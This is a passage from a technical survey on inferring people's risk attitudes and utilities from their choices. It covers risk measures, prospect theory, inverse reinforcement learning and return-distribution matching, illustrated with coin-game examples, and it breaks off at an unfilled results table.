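Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) reply that people don't refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. For example, a person with the square-root curve from the coin game refuses to risk €100 to win €110 until their wealth reaches about €551, and accepts from then on. Exponential curves have no such turning point. A person whose exponential curve makes them just cautious enough to refuse the small bet also refuses every 50-50 bet that could lose them €764.

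Cox and Sadiraj replied in the same year that utility can apply to income from the gamble instead of total wealth. Utility learning also applies utility to income, since $U$ starts from zero in each game. But then a curve learned from a game with €100 prizes is little help in predicting how the person would invest their savings. Rabin favoured loss aversion, meaning that losses weigh more than equal gains.

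### What the inferred curve absorbs

If people distort probabilities, utility learning attributes the distortion to the value of money. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992 that people replace the probability $p$ of a prize with the weight

$$w(p)=\frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma+(1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61 for gains. Small chances then count for more than they should, and large ones for less.

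A hypothetical person has these weights and values every euro equally. An interviewer names various sure amounts and asks, for each one, what chance of winning €100, and otherwise nothing, would be equally good to them.

| Sure amount | Chance they name | If risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 3.0% | 10% |
| €20 | 11.6% | 20% |
| €30 | 26.6% | 30% |
| €50 | 64.6% | 50% |
| €90 | 98.7% | 90% |

An observer who assumes expected utility reads the middle column as a utility curve, convex for small amounts and concave for large ones. For a choice between a sure €20 and an even chance of €10 or €30, this curve predicts that the person will choose the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.148 against 0.116 for the sure €20. But the person values the gamble at $10+20\,w(0.5)$, or €18.41, and takes the €20.

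This may be one more reason why the lab members' standard-gamble curves predicted their plans for the five-step game so poorly.

### Caution as a set of probabilities

A coherent risk measure keeps the value of money linear and puts the caution into the probabilities. As in the model that Chen and colleagues used, the person judges each option by its worst expected return over a set $\mathcal P$ of probability distributions:

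$$V(G)=\min_{q\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_q[G].$$

If $\mathcal P$ contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every distribution, only the worst possible outcome matters to them.

The standard example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Its set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times its true probability. With $\alpha=0.8$, the worst distribution in the set for the coin game gives tails a probability of 62.5 per cent, so a player values a flip at €37.50 and takes the €40.

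A simpler member of this family values a gamble at the midpoint between its average and worst outcomes. It fits both of Allais's choices. In the first, Option B averages €1.39 million but can pay nothing, so it is worth €0.695 million, less than the sure €1 million. In the second, Option A is worth €0.055 million and Option B €0.25 million. Someone who values gambles this way would refuse to risk losing €100 to win €110 on a coin flip, but would risk losing €1,000 to win anything above €3,000, so Rabin's conclusion doesn't follow.

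Coherent risk measures also limit which preferences can be represented. Multiplying all the stakes by 1,000 multiplies every value by 1,000, so a person who prefers €40 to a coin flip for €100 must also prefer €40,000 to a coin flip for €100,000. Adding a sure amount to every option raises every value by that amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so past winnings have no effect on the choices of a person who judges only what is still to come.

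The effect of past winnings depends on whether the person applies the measure once to the total or again at every step. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study the step-by-step version for a family that includes CVaR. They replace the average over next states in backward induction with the risk measure $\rho$:

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\rho_{s'\sim p_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

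This always leads to an optimal Markovian policy, though usually a more cautious one than applying the measure to the total.

In the coin game, the two lead to different choices even with the same $\alpha$ of 0.8. A player who applies CVaR at every step values each flip at €37.50, so they never flip and leave with €120. A player who applies it to the total does best to flip first. After heads, they take the sure €40 twice, for a total of €180. After tails, they flip again, and after a second tails they flip a third time. The CVaR of this plan is about €127.

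The second player may not keep to the plan. If they reconsider with one round left and nothing won, a flip is worth only €37.50 to them, so they would rather take the €40. An observer who wants to infer $\alpha$ has to know whether the player reconsiders during the game.

### Learning the set from choices

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) showed how to infer the set of probability distributions from behaviour. The demonstrator minimises costs, so the worst case is the highest expected cost. In the simplest version, the observer knows the costs and sees one decision at a time.

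Suppose a driver chooses a gap of $u$ metres to the car in front, which may brake. The cost is $(10-u)^2$ if it brakes and $u^2$ if it doesn't. A risk-neutral driver who knows that the probability of braking is 0.3 would keep a gap of 3 metres, but this one keeps 4. The method works as follows:

1. Find the distributions under which a small change in the action would not reduce the expected cost. Here a gap of 4 metres requires a braking probability of 0.4.
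2. Compute the highest expected cost of the action under those distributions, which is $0.4\times36+0.6\times16=24$.
3. Discard every distribution under which the action would cost more than that. The condition $36v+16(1-v)\le24$ rules out any braking probability $v$ above 0.4.

The observer repeats this for each recorded choice and keeps what remains. If the choices are optimal, the result always contains the true set. Because the driver chooses from a continuous range, one action determines the upper end of the set exactly, whereas taking the €40 gave only an inequality.

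The lower end of the range remains unknown, because a driver who considers every probability from 0 to 0.4 keeps the same gap as one who mistakenly believes the probability is exactly 0.4. To tell them apart, the observer needs a situation in which braking is the better outcome. The cautious driver would then act as if the probability were 0, while the mistaken one would still act on 0.4.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, prove that the method eventually predicts the demonstrator's action in every state of a given region. The proof requires known costs that are strictly convex in the action, and infinitely many optimal choices, made in states that come arbitrarily close to every state in the region. It doesn't show that the observer has found the true set. In a simulation with three possible disturbances,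 the estimated set came close to the true one after about 20 choices.

That result covers single decisions. The wider question is when behaviour identifies a coherent risk measure. Cheng and colleagues described this question as largely unresolved, and avoided it by starting their interviews from a finite list of candidates.

For longer tasks, Majumdar and colleagues divide time into two phases. In the "prepare" phase, the demonstrator gets into a good position before the next random event. In the "react" phase, the event has happened and its effect is known. The react phase involves no risk, so ordinary IRL can infer the costs from it. The observer then uses these costs to infer the set of probabilities from the prepare phase.

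The observer also has to work out how the demonstrator would have reacted to events that didn't happen. The method solves a deterministic planning problem for each possible event to predict that reaction. The method assumes that people look ahead to only one random event at a time.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people who used a joystick to follow a simulated car as closely as possible without passing it. The leading car chose one of five speeds at random every two seconds. Some participants dropped back just before each change and then caught up, while others stayed close throughout. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and predicted the next minute.

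The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten participants, with errors up to about 30 per cent smaller. But for participant 9 its error was more than twice as large (11.6 against 5.6). The inferred set for this person covered almost every possible distribution, which suggests that one minute of driving was too little to narrow it down. This large error offset most of the gains, so the average error over all ten people was 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one.

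Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment in a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked with probability 0.3 each, and changed lanes with probability 0.1. Their model had drivers look ahead to two random events, which made the original method intractable. They instead assumed that drivers chose from a short list of manoeuvres and were more likely to choose those with lower costs. They then used maximum likelihood to fit the costs and the set of probability distributions representing the driver's risk attitude. This approach lost the original method's guarantees.

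The new model predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral one for all ten drivers. The improvement ranged from 2.6 to 22 per cent and averaged 10.6 per cent. Retuning the costs alone didn't produce this improvement. For the driver with the largest gain, the inferred costs were similar in both models, so the gain came mainly from the set of probabilities.

It is less clear that the set measures caution. For that driver, the inferred probabilities of braking ran from about 0.5 to 0.85, which excludes the true value of 0.3. Nobody had told the participants the probabilities, and they had only a short time to learn them, so a driver who overestimated how often the leading car brakes would produce the same kind of result as a cautious one.

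### Prospect theory with noisy choices

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point $y_0$. Its value function is

$$v(y)=\begin{cases}k_+(y-y_0)^{\zeta_+}, & y>y_0\\ -k_-(y_0-y)^{\zeta_-}, & y\le y_0.\end{cases}$$

If $k_-$ exceeds $k_+$, losses weigh more than equal gains. Exponents below 1 make the person cautious about gains and bold about losses.

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build this function into an MDP. They don't apply $v$ to the total. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the number that makes the expected value of the surprise equal to zero:

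$$\mathbb E\Big[v\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)\Big]=0,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts the future. (They allow targets other than zero, but use zero in their experiments.)

Suppose a coin-game player counts losses twice as much as gains, with both exponents equal to 1 and no discounting. Their value $z$ for a flip satisfies $\tfrac12(100-z)=\tfrac12\cdot2z$, so $z$ is €33.33 and they take the €40. The model measures gains and losses against what the player expected a moment ago, so it can't describe Frank, the game-show contestant who seemed to judge offers by the large prize he had already lost.

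The observer sees states and actions and assumes noisy choices, with the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Ratliff and Mazumdar then adjust the parameters of $v$ by gradient descent to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Each step requires the derivative of $Q$ with respect to those parameters, which they prove solves an equation similar to the one for $Q$ and can be computed by repeated substitution.

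For exponents below 1, the standard value function is infinitely steep at the reference point, so the proof fails. Ratliff and Mazumdar avoid this by shifting both halves of the curve slightly. Their version was also faster to fit.

The tests used only simulated demonstrators, which moved around a grid where each step went in the intended direction 93 per cent of the time. The models fitted to 1,000 recorded runs per demonstrator always reproduced the most likely path. The search can stop at a poor local solution, so the fitting procedure started it from five random points and kept the best result.

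The fitted parameters can give a good match without being the true ones. Multiplying $k_+$ and $k_-$ by the same number leaves the equation for $Q$ unchanged, so an observer can infer only their ratio from behaviour. The observer also has to supply the reference point, and Ratliff and Mazumdar list estimating it as an open problem.

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in the first version of *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee for the amount of data. After $n$ visits to a state with $A$ available actions, the fitted and true action probabilities there differ, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

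$$A\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{2A}{\delta}}$$

plus the error of the fit. With eight actions and $\delta=0.05$, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes about 74,000 visits to that one state. The bound covers predicted behaviour and leaves the accuracy of $v$ open.

The evidence from people comes from *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013), which introduced this way of applying $v$. Its model fitted people's choices in a sequential investment task significantly better than either ordinary reinforcement learning or an expected utility model. Brain scans taken during the task also showed activity that followed the model's prediction errors. People in such a task are still learning what each action pays, so the result may not carry over to someone who already knows the probabilities.

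### A utility for every payment

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, apply the utility function to each period separately. Their demonstrator is an investor whose automated adviser wants to learn both a utility $u$ and a discount function $d$, which gives less weight to later periods. In simplified form, the investor maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_h d_h\,u(c_h)\Big],$$

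where $c_h$ is the amount consumed in period $h$. They give conditions under which behaviour identifies these preferences, and fit them by maximum likelihood to noisy choices. The tests used simulated investment problems.

Valuing each payment separately differs from applying a utility function to the total, even when both utility functions are square roots. Suppose one coin flip decides two payments. In the linked plan, heads pays €100 both now and later, and tails pays nothing. In the opposite plan, heads pays €100 now and tails pays €100 later. A person with a concave utility of the total prefers the opposite plan, which guarantees €100. Someone who values each payment separately is indifferent for any $u$ and any discount function, because each payment has the same even chance of being €100 in both plans.

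Choices without risk also give information about $u$ in this model. A person who prefers two payments of €45 to a single payment of €100 reveals that $u$ is concave, while anyone with an increasing utility of the total would take the €100. But $u$ describes both a dislike of risk and a wish for steady income, and a person can have one without the other.

Past earnings can affect the choices only indirectly, because wealth is part of the state and limits what the investor can spend later.

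### Learning how a person plans

Instead of choosing a formula for risk attitude, an observer could train a neural network to plan as the person does. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Their network $f_\phi$ takes the transition probabilities and rewards of an environment and returns a policy:

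$$\hat\pi=f_\phi(p,r).$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ until the policy matches the demonstrations. The observer can then hold the network fixed and search for the reward that best explains behaviour in a new environment.

Behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their planning, so Shah and colleagues either trained the network on some tasks with known rewards or assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

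In tests with simulated demonstrators, learning the planner sometimes inferred better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so that result is weak evidence about what the approach could do now. A better network would still not produce a utility curve. It might predict that someone will take the €40, but an adviser couldn't use it to work out how much better off that choice makes them.

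### Choosing between the models

| Model | Effect of past reward | Known reward needed? | What behaviour can identify | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the total | Yes, unless the curve is linear or exponential | Yes | The whole curve, given enough environments | Finite-sample bounds for both algorithms |
| Coherent measure of what is to come | None | No, costs can be fitted too | Actions, for single decisions with known convex costs | Correct predictions in the limit |
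| Prospect theory applied to surprises | None | Yes | At most the ratio of $k_-$ to $k_+$, not their sizes | Bound on the policy in each visited state |
| Utility of each payment | Only through the state | Yes, payments | Utility and discounting, under stated conditions | Likelihood concave near the solution |
| Learned planner | Only if the input includes it | In some tasks, or near-optimal behaviour | No general result | None |

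The finite-sample bounds in the first row make utility learning look stronger than it is in practice, because they hold only if the person really does maximise expected utility. If they don't, more data leads to a more precise estimate of the wrong curve. An observer who can choose the environments should therefore test the model before estimating it. All four people below would take the €40 if they had won nothing, but the other two choices set the first and the last of them apart:

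| Person | Flip or €40, nothing won | Flip or €40, €100 won | Linked or opposite payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility of the total | €40 | flip | opposite |
| CVaR at each step, $\alpha=0.8$ | €40 | €40 | opposite |
| Losses count 5/3 as much as gains | €40 | €40 | opposite |
| Square-root utility of each payment | €40 | €40 | indifferent |

The two people in the middle rows both value a fair coin flip for €100 at exactly €37.50, so no choice between that flip and a sure amount can tell them apart. A gamble with three equally likely prizes of €0, €50 and €100 can distinguish them, because it is worth €37.50 to the person with CVaR and €40.91 to the loss-averse one. If the observer offers a choice between this gamble and a sure €39, only the person with CVaR will take the €39.

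## When the reward is unknown or the choices are imperfect

Utility learning requires the observer to know the rewards and the demonstrator to choose perfectly. If the observer doesn't know the rewards, a cautious choice can reflect either the demonstrator's attitude to risk or the value they place on each outcome.

When all the reward in a process arrives at the last step, the return is a single reward $r$, and the person maximises $\mathbb E[U(r)]$. A risk-neutral person whose reward for the same outcome is $U(r)$ maximises the same quantity, so the two always behave alike. For example, someone who takes €40 over a coin flip for €100 may have a reward proportional to the money and a square-root utility, or may be risk-neutral with a reward of 1 for €100 and 0.63 for €40. Changing the odds can't distinguish these explanations, because every gamble has the same value under both. The theorem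 that choices in enough environments determine $U$ therefore fails when the rewards are unknown.

### Separating the reward from the utility

When rewards arrive over several steps, choices made after different past earnings can distinguish a risk-sensitive person from a risk-neutral one with a different reward function. The person with the utility $\ln(1+x)$ values an even chance of €200 at €13.18 when they have earned nothing, and at €73.36 when they have earned €100. Offered a sure €20 instead, they take it in the first case and gamble in the second. A risk-neutral person's best action depends only on the state and the step, whatever the reward function, so they would switch like this only if the €20 and the gamble were equally good to them.

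But the person with the logarithmic utility also acts this way when the sure amount is €70. To match both choices, a risk-neutral person would have to value €20 and €70 the same as the gamble, and so the same as each other. An observer who assumes only that people prefer €70 to €20 can therefore reject risk neutrality without knowing the rewards.

This rules out a linear utility but doesn't determine the true one. The observer can't learn the unit of reward, for example, because halving every reward and replacing $U(G)$ with $U(2G)$ leaves every choice unchanged. Adding the same constant to every reward only shifts the utility curve sideways, and neither change turns a concave curve into a convex one.

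The argument also requires the reward to depend only on the state, the action and the step. If the reward can depend on the whole history, a risk-neutral explanation always exists, with a final reward equal to the utility of the total return. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli represent a person's preferences between whole histories by assigning values to those histories. These values can represent more preferences than step-by-step rewards can, but finding the best policy for them is intractable in general. They therefore approximate the values with step-by-step rewards and bound how much worse the resulting policy can be. A utility of the total return falls between step-by-step rewards and values of whole histories, because the past affects it only through the total reward so far.

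Choices without risk offer another way to separate the reward from the utility. When the transitions are deterministic, people with any increasing $U$ choose the highest total reward, so their choices reveal only the reward. Suppose someone prefers €100 to one day off, but two days off to €100. The reward for a day off must lie between half the reward for €100 and all of it. Longer processes allow finer comparisons, such as five days off against three payments. The observer could then use these rewards to learn $U$ from risky choices, much as Majumdar and colleagues inferred drivers' costs from the phase without risk. Lazzati and Metelli leave the general problem of learning both the reward and $U$ from demonstrations to future work.

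### Goals and planning methods

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument from 2018 goes further. For any goal, some planning method turns that goal into the observed policy, so even complete knowledge of the policy doesn't determine the goal. Here are four explanations of the coin-game player who takes the €40 only after two tails:

| What the player wants | How the player plans |
|---|---|
| Money, with a square-root utility | Picks the best action |
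| To perform exactly these actions | Picks the best action |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed rule |
| To avoid money, with the square-root utility reversed | Picks the worst action |

More observations can't separate the four explanations, because they all predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simple explanations isn't enough, since the odd ones can be about as simple as the sensible one.

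The usual reply is that modest assumptions rule out most of these explanations. If the reward is money and the player prefers more of it, only the explanation in the first row remains. Utility learning makes both assumptions, but it also assumes that the player maximises expected utility, which is much less certain than that the player prefers more money.

The same problem appears in economics. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a model where the observer must infer the rewards, the person's beliefs about transitions and the discount factor. With four states and three actions, their formula gives 57 unknowns, but the person's choice probabilities provide only eight numbers.

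They also give a simple reward, the logarithm of each action's observed frequency, that fits any noisy behaviour perfectly. Under their standard model of noisy choice, every state then has the same value, so the transition probabilities make no difference. If someone chooses to flip a fair coin 80 per cent of the time, this reward predicts that they will flip just as often when the coin can't land on heads.

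Economists usually avoid such answers by fixing the reward of one action in each state. If they choose the wrong value, the model still fits perfectly but can predict wrongly. A better solution is to observe the person in a second environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant, if the model of choice is right. Some predictions are the same under every explanation that fits, so an observer can make them without choosing among the explanations.

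### Noisy and suboptimal choices

The inferred utility depends on what the observer assumes about the person's mistakes. Suppose someone chooses many times between a sure €40 and an even chance of €100, and takes the €40 79 per cent of the time. Let the utility of €100 be 1. The table gives the inferred utility of €40 under three assumptions that Lazzati and Metelli compare for rewards. In the last three rows, the log-odds of taking the €40 equal $\alpha$ times the difference in expected utility.

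| Assumption about the choices | Inferred utility of €40 |
|---|---|
| Every choice is optimal | exactly 0.5 |
| The average loss from mistakes is at most 0.05 | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Noisy choice, $\alpha=5$ | 0.76 |
| Noisy choice, $\alpha=10$ | 0.63 |
| Noisy choice, $\alpha=20$ | 0.57 |

Under the first assumption, the person never makes mistakes and would choose both options only if they were equally good, so the observer concludes that they are, despite the clear preference for the €40. The second assumption allows for mistakes but leaves a wide range of possible answers. The third gives a precise answer that depends on $\alpha$.

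A wrong $\alpha$ can even reverse the inferred attitude to risk. A slightly risk-averse person might assign €40 a utility of 0.45. With $\alpha=10$, they choose it 38 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that $\alpha$ is 4 infers a utility of 0.375, which is below the risk-neutral value of 0.4, and concludes that the person is risk-seeking.

Mistakes can also be informative if the observer knows how bad they are. Suppose the person values €40 at 0.63 but flips by mistake. An observer who knows that the mistake lost at most 0.15 in utility can conclude that €40 is worth at most 0.65. Correctly taking the €40 would have shown only that it is worth at least 0.5. Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that data from suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the feasible set of rewards in this way, but they also required an optimal demonstrator.

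Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove that requirement. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer states an upper bound $\epsilon^k$ on the expected reward lost through mistakes. They keep every reward that satisfies

$$\max_\pi J^\pi(r)-J^{\pi_k}(r)\le\epsilon^k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $J^\pi(r)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$. This is like giving each demonstrator a separate threshold $\Delta$. A new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and must shrink it if they often do things that nobody did before and their bound is small enough. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations of state and action, for example, and the new one spends a fifth of their time on others, a bound below 0.004 is enough. (The rewards in this calculation add up to 1, so typical rewards are small too.)

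Kim and colleagues prove two results about how well the remaining rewards explain the best policy. In the first, accuracy depends on how closely some weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour matches that policy, and on the size of their mistakes. The second holds even if no demonstrator is close to the best policy, as long as the demonstrators' bounds together exclude every reward that explains that policy badly.

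They also construct cases in which two standard methods, fitting a model of noisy choice and learning from rankings of demonstrators, stay wrong by a fixed amount however small the first error bound becomes. Methods that model noisy choice tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it is a mistake.

Someone has to supply the bounds, though, and a wrong bound can exclude the true utility. In the coin-flip example, a stated maximum loss of 0.1 would do this by limiting the value of €40 to 0.6. Combining choices from several people is also riskier when inferring utilities than when inferring rewards, because people doing the same job may share a goal but probably don't share an attitude to risk. An observer would do better to combine one person's choices from several environments.

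### Mistaken beliefs

Economists call the assumption that people know the true probabilities "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. In the coin game, a single wrong belief can produce the same dependence on past earnings as a square-root utility.

Suppose a risk-neutral player doesn't know that the coin is fair. They estimate the chance of heads as

$$\frac{\text{heads so far}+2}{\text{flips so far}+4}.$$

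| Results so far | Estimated chance of heads | Average payoff from one flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | €50 |
| One tails | 40% | €40 |
| Two tails | 33% | €33 |
| One heads, one tails | 50% | €50 |
| One heads | 60% | €60 |
| Two heads | 67% | €67 |

After one tails, a flip and the sure €40 have the same average payoff for that round. The flip is still better because the player learns more about the coin before the last round. With the best choice in the last round included, flipping is worth €84 and taking the €40 is worth €80. So this player takes the €40 after two tails and flips otherwise, exactly as the player with the square-root utility does.

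An observer who assumes the player's beliefs are correct would wrongly rule out risk neutrality. To tell the players apart, the observer could use a new coin in each round. The player who was learning about the old coin would then flip even after two tails, while the player with the square-root utility would still take the €40.

Fixed wrong beliefs need a different test, in which the observer moves the prize to another outcome. Someone who thinks a fair coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing heads will take €45 over €100 on heads, even if they are risk-neutral. If the prize moves to tails, they will refuse the €45 because they value the flip at €60. Someone with correct beliefs who takes the €45 because they are risk-averse would take it both times. The test doesn't work for someone who distrusts every gamble, since they act as if any prize were less likely than it is. The inferred utility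 curve would then reflect that distrust as well as their attitude to risk, as happens with probability distortion.

### A wrong model of behaviour

The observer can also be wrong about what the person maximises. Suppose someone in a five-step environment takes a guaranteed €90 at the first step instead of a guaranteed €100 at the last. They may be impatient. But a utility function of the total return ignores when the money arrives, so anyone with a strictly increasing one would wait. TRACTOR-UL would move the utilities of €90 and €100 together until the curve between them was flat. An adviser reading that curve would think the client didn't care about the extra €10.

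In 2024, Skalse and Abate concluded that even a slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. A utility curve has fewer unknown values than a reward function, which may limit the errors, but their result doesn't show by how much.

### Copying the return distribution

An observer who wants to imitate someone doesn't have to explain their choices. The same policy can reproduce the person's results whether they are cautious, mistaken or both. In return distribution matching, Lazzati and Metelli look for a policy $\pi$ whose return distribution $\eta^\pi$ is as close as possible to the demonstrator's, $\eta^E$. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the area between the two cumulative distributions:

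$$W(\eta^\pi,\eta^E)=\int\big|F_{\eta^\pi}(x)-F_{\eta^E}(x)\big|\,dx.$$

This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the coin game, the average returns of flipping in every round and of taking the €40 after two tails differ by €2.50. Turning the first policy's return distribution into the second's requires moving a probability of 1/8 from €0 to €40 and another 1/8 from €100 to €40, so the distance is $40/8+60/8$, or €12.50.

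If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the average returns differ by at most $\epsilon$, and the averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes differ by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. The second bound is weak for rare disasters, since a distance of €10 ensures only that the averages over the worst 5 per cent are within €200 of each other. For any utility with slope at most $L$, the expected utilities differ by at most $L\epsilon$. A close copy therefore gives the demonstrator nearly the same expected utility as the original, even though the observer never learns $U$. In the earlier example, where the demonstrator took a sure €50 over a 9 per cent chance of €100, a wrong but feasible utility could lead the imitator to gamble, whereas matching returns leads to the sure €50.

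A policy that imitates the demonstrator may need to take past earnings into account. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which chance first pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the demonstrator then chooses to receive either 1 or 0 for certain. The demonstrator always picks the amount that brings the total to exactly 1. A Markovian policy, which ignores past earnings, can't do this, and the return distribution of every such policy is at a distance of 0.5 from the demonstrator's. After winning 1, the demonstrator turns down another 1, which no one with a strictly increasing utility would do. Return distribution matching can therefore imitate behaviour that utility learning can't explain.

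### Two algorithms for matching returns

Both algorithms are given the reward and round it to a grid with step $\theta$, which adds an error of at most $H\theta$ for the best policy available on the grid. RS-BC (Risk-Sensitive Behavior Cloning) doesn't need the transition probabilities. For each state, step and rounded total, it counts how often the demonstrator took each action in the recorded runs, then chooses actions with the same frequencies. For combinations that never occurred in the data, it picks an action at random.

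RS-KT (Risk-Sensitive imitation with Known Transition) matches the demonstrator's return distribution rather than copying individual actions. It estimates that distribution from the recorded runs, then uses the known transition probabilities to find the policy whose return distribution is closest. This search is a linear program over how often the policy visits each combination of step, state, total reward so far and action.

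To reach a distance of $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, these numbers of recorded runs are enough:

$$\text{RS-BC: }\widetilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\frac{SH^6\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^3}\big(A+\ln(1/\delta)\big)\Big),\qquad \text{RS-KT: }\mathcal O\Big(\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

The bound for RS-KT doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. With four states, three actions, five steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and ignoring constants and some logarithms, the formulas give about 1.1 billion runs for RS-BC and 7,500 for RS-KT. Both guarantees hold for any demonstrator, including one who makes mistakes, but the copy then includes them.

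The choice of distance also matters. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, treats returns of €100 and €100.01 as completely different. Lazzati and Metelli construct an environment in which every path has a different return, so matching the probabilities requires learning what the demonstrator does after almost every history. Even with full knowledge of the environment and $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ recorded runs (999,999 for $S=11$ states and $H=7$ steps), the expected total variation is at least $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it barely increases when two nearly equal returns are confused.

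When the reward is unknown, they ask for a policy that matches the demonstrator's returns under every possible reward at once:

$$\min_\pi\max_r W(\eta^\pi_r,\eta^E_r).$$

A solution also matches the demonstrator under the true reward, so the observer doesn't have to separate the reward from the utility. Estimating all these return distributions takes at most on the order of $SAH^3\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ runs, up to logarithms, or about 450,000 in the same example. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy fitted to these estimates is within $2\epsilon$ of the demonstrator under every reward, if the transition probabilities are known. They don't have an efficient way to compute such a policy.

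### What the simulations found

Lazzati and Metelli tested the known-reward algorithms on 50 randomly generated environments with random demonstrators. They compared them with two methods that produce Markovian policies, ordinary behaviour cloning and MIMIC-MD, which uses the transition probabilities. These are the average Wasserstein distances with two states, two actions, five steps and a grid step of 0.05:

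| Recorded runs | RS-BC | RS-KT | Behaviour cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The Markovian methods stop improving because they can't use past earnings. RS-BC does better than RS-KT here, even though its bound is much worse. With a coarser grid step of 0.5, RS-BC's distance at 10,000 runs is 0.022, while RS-KT's rises to 0.106, which is worse than ordinary behaviour cloning's. Ordinary behaviour cloning does best when the demonstrator's policy is Markovian.

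RS-KT's advantage appears in large environments. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC's distance was still 0.166 after 10,000 runs. Lazzati and Metelli didn't run RS-KT at that size because the linear program was too slow. Instead, they measured the error of its first step, which estimates the return distribution, and found it was 0.008. The final policy's distance should be at most about twice that.

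None of the demonstrators were people. The copy is also tied to the environment in which the observer recorded it. Suppose the coin now lands on heads nine times in ten, and the observer still tries to match the returns of the square-root player from the fair coin. The distance from those returns is €77.50 for taking the €40 in every round and about €123 for flipping in every round. Of these two policies, the observer would therefore choose the sure €120, although the player would much prefer to flip for an average of €270. The observer needs the player's utility to predict that preference.

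### Learning a distribution of rewards

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also compare whole return distributions, but they do so to infer an unknown reward. They model the reward for an action in a given state as random. Methods that match only average returns may miss the difference between two rewards that have the same average but very different spreads.

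They use first-order stochastic dominance. One return distribution dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of exceeding every amount. Everyone with an increasing utility then finds it at least as good. If $Z^E$ is the demonstrator's return and $Z^\pi$ the return of the learned policy, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_r\int\big[F_{Z^E}(z)-F_{Z^\pi}(z)\big]_+dz+\mathcal H(\pi)+\psi(r).$$

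The brackets keep only positive differences, so the integral measures how far the demonstrator's returns are from dominating the learned policy's. The term $\mathcal H$ favours varied actions, and $\psi$ keeps the reward close to prior expectations. In the coin game, if the demonstrator takes the €40 after two tails and the learned policy always flips, the integral is €7.50, which comes from the learned policy's better chance of winning at least €100. The integral excludes the other €5 of the Wasserstein distance, where the demonstrator does better.

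The algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward distribution to reduce this integral and improving the policy. The exact policy step is intractable, so Wu and colleagues instead maximise a fixed risk measure, usually the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns. They prove that the algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the objective. Reaching an average squared gradient of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations.

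In a small grid world, a risk-averse demonstrator could go to a goal with a reliable reward or one with a random reward, and chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. Wu and colleagues' method found both goals and the high variance of the random reward, while a Bayesian method that matched only averages missed the variance. The researchers also applied their method to 159 recordings of freely moving mice. The inferred average rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward.

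In another test, simulated robots risked a random penalty if they moved too fast or leaned too far. Wu and colleagues trained risk-averse demonstrators and gave each method ten recorded runs. ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL are risk-neutral methods. The table shows average scores:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
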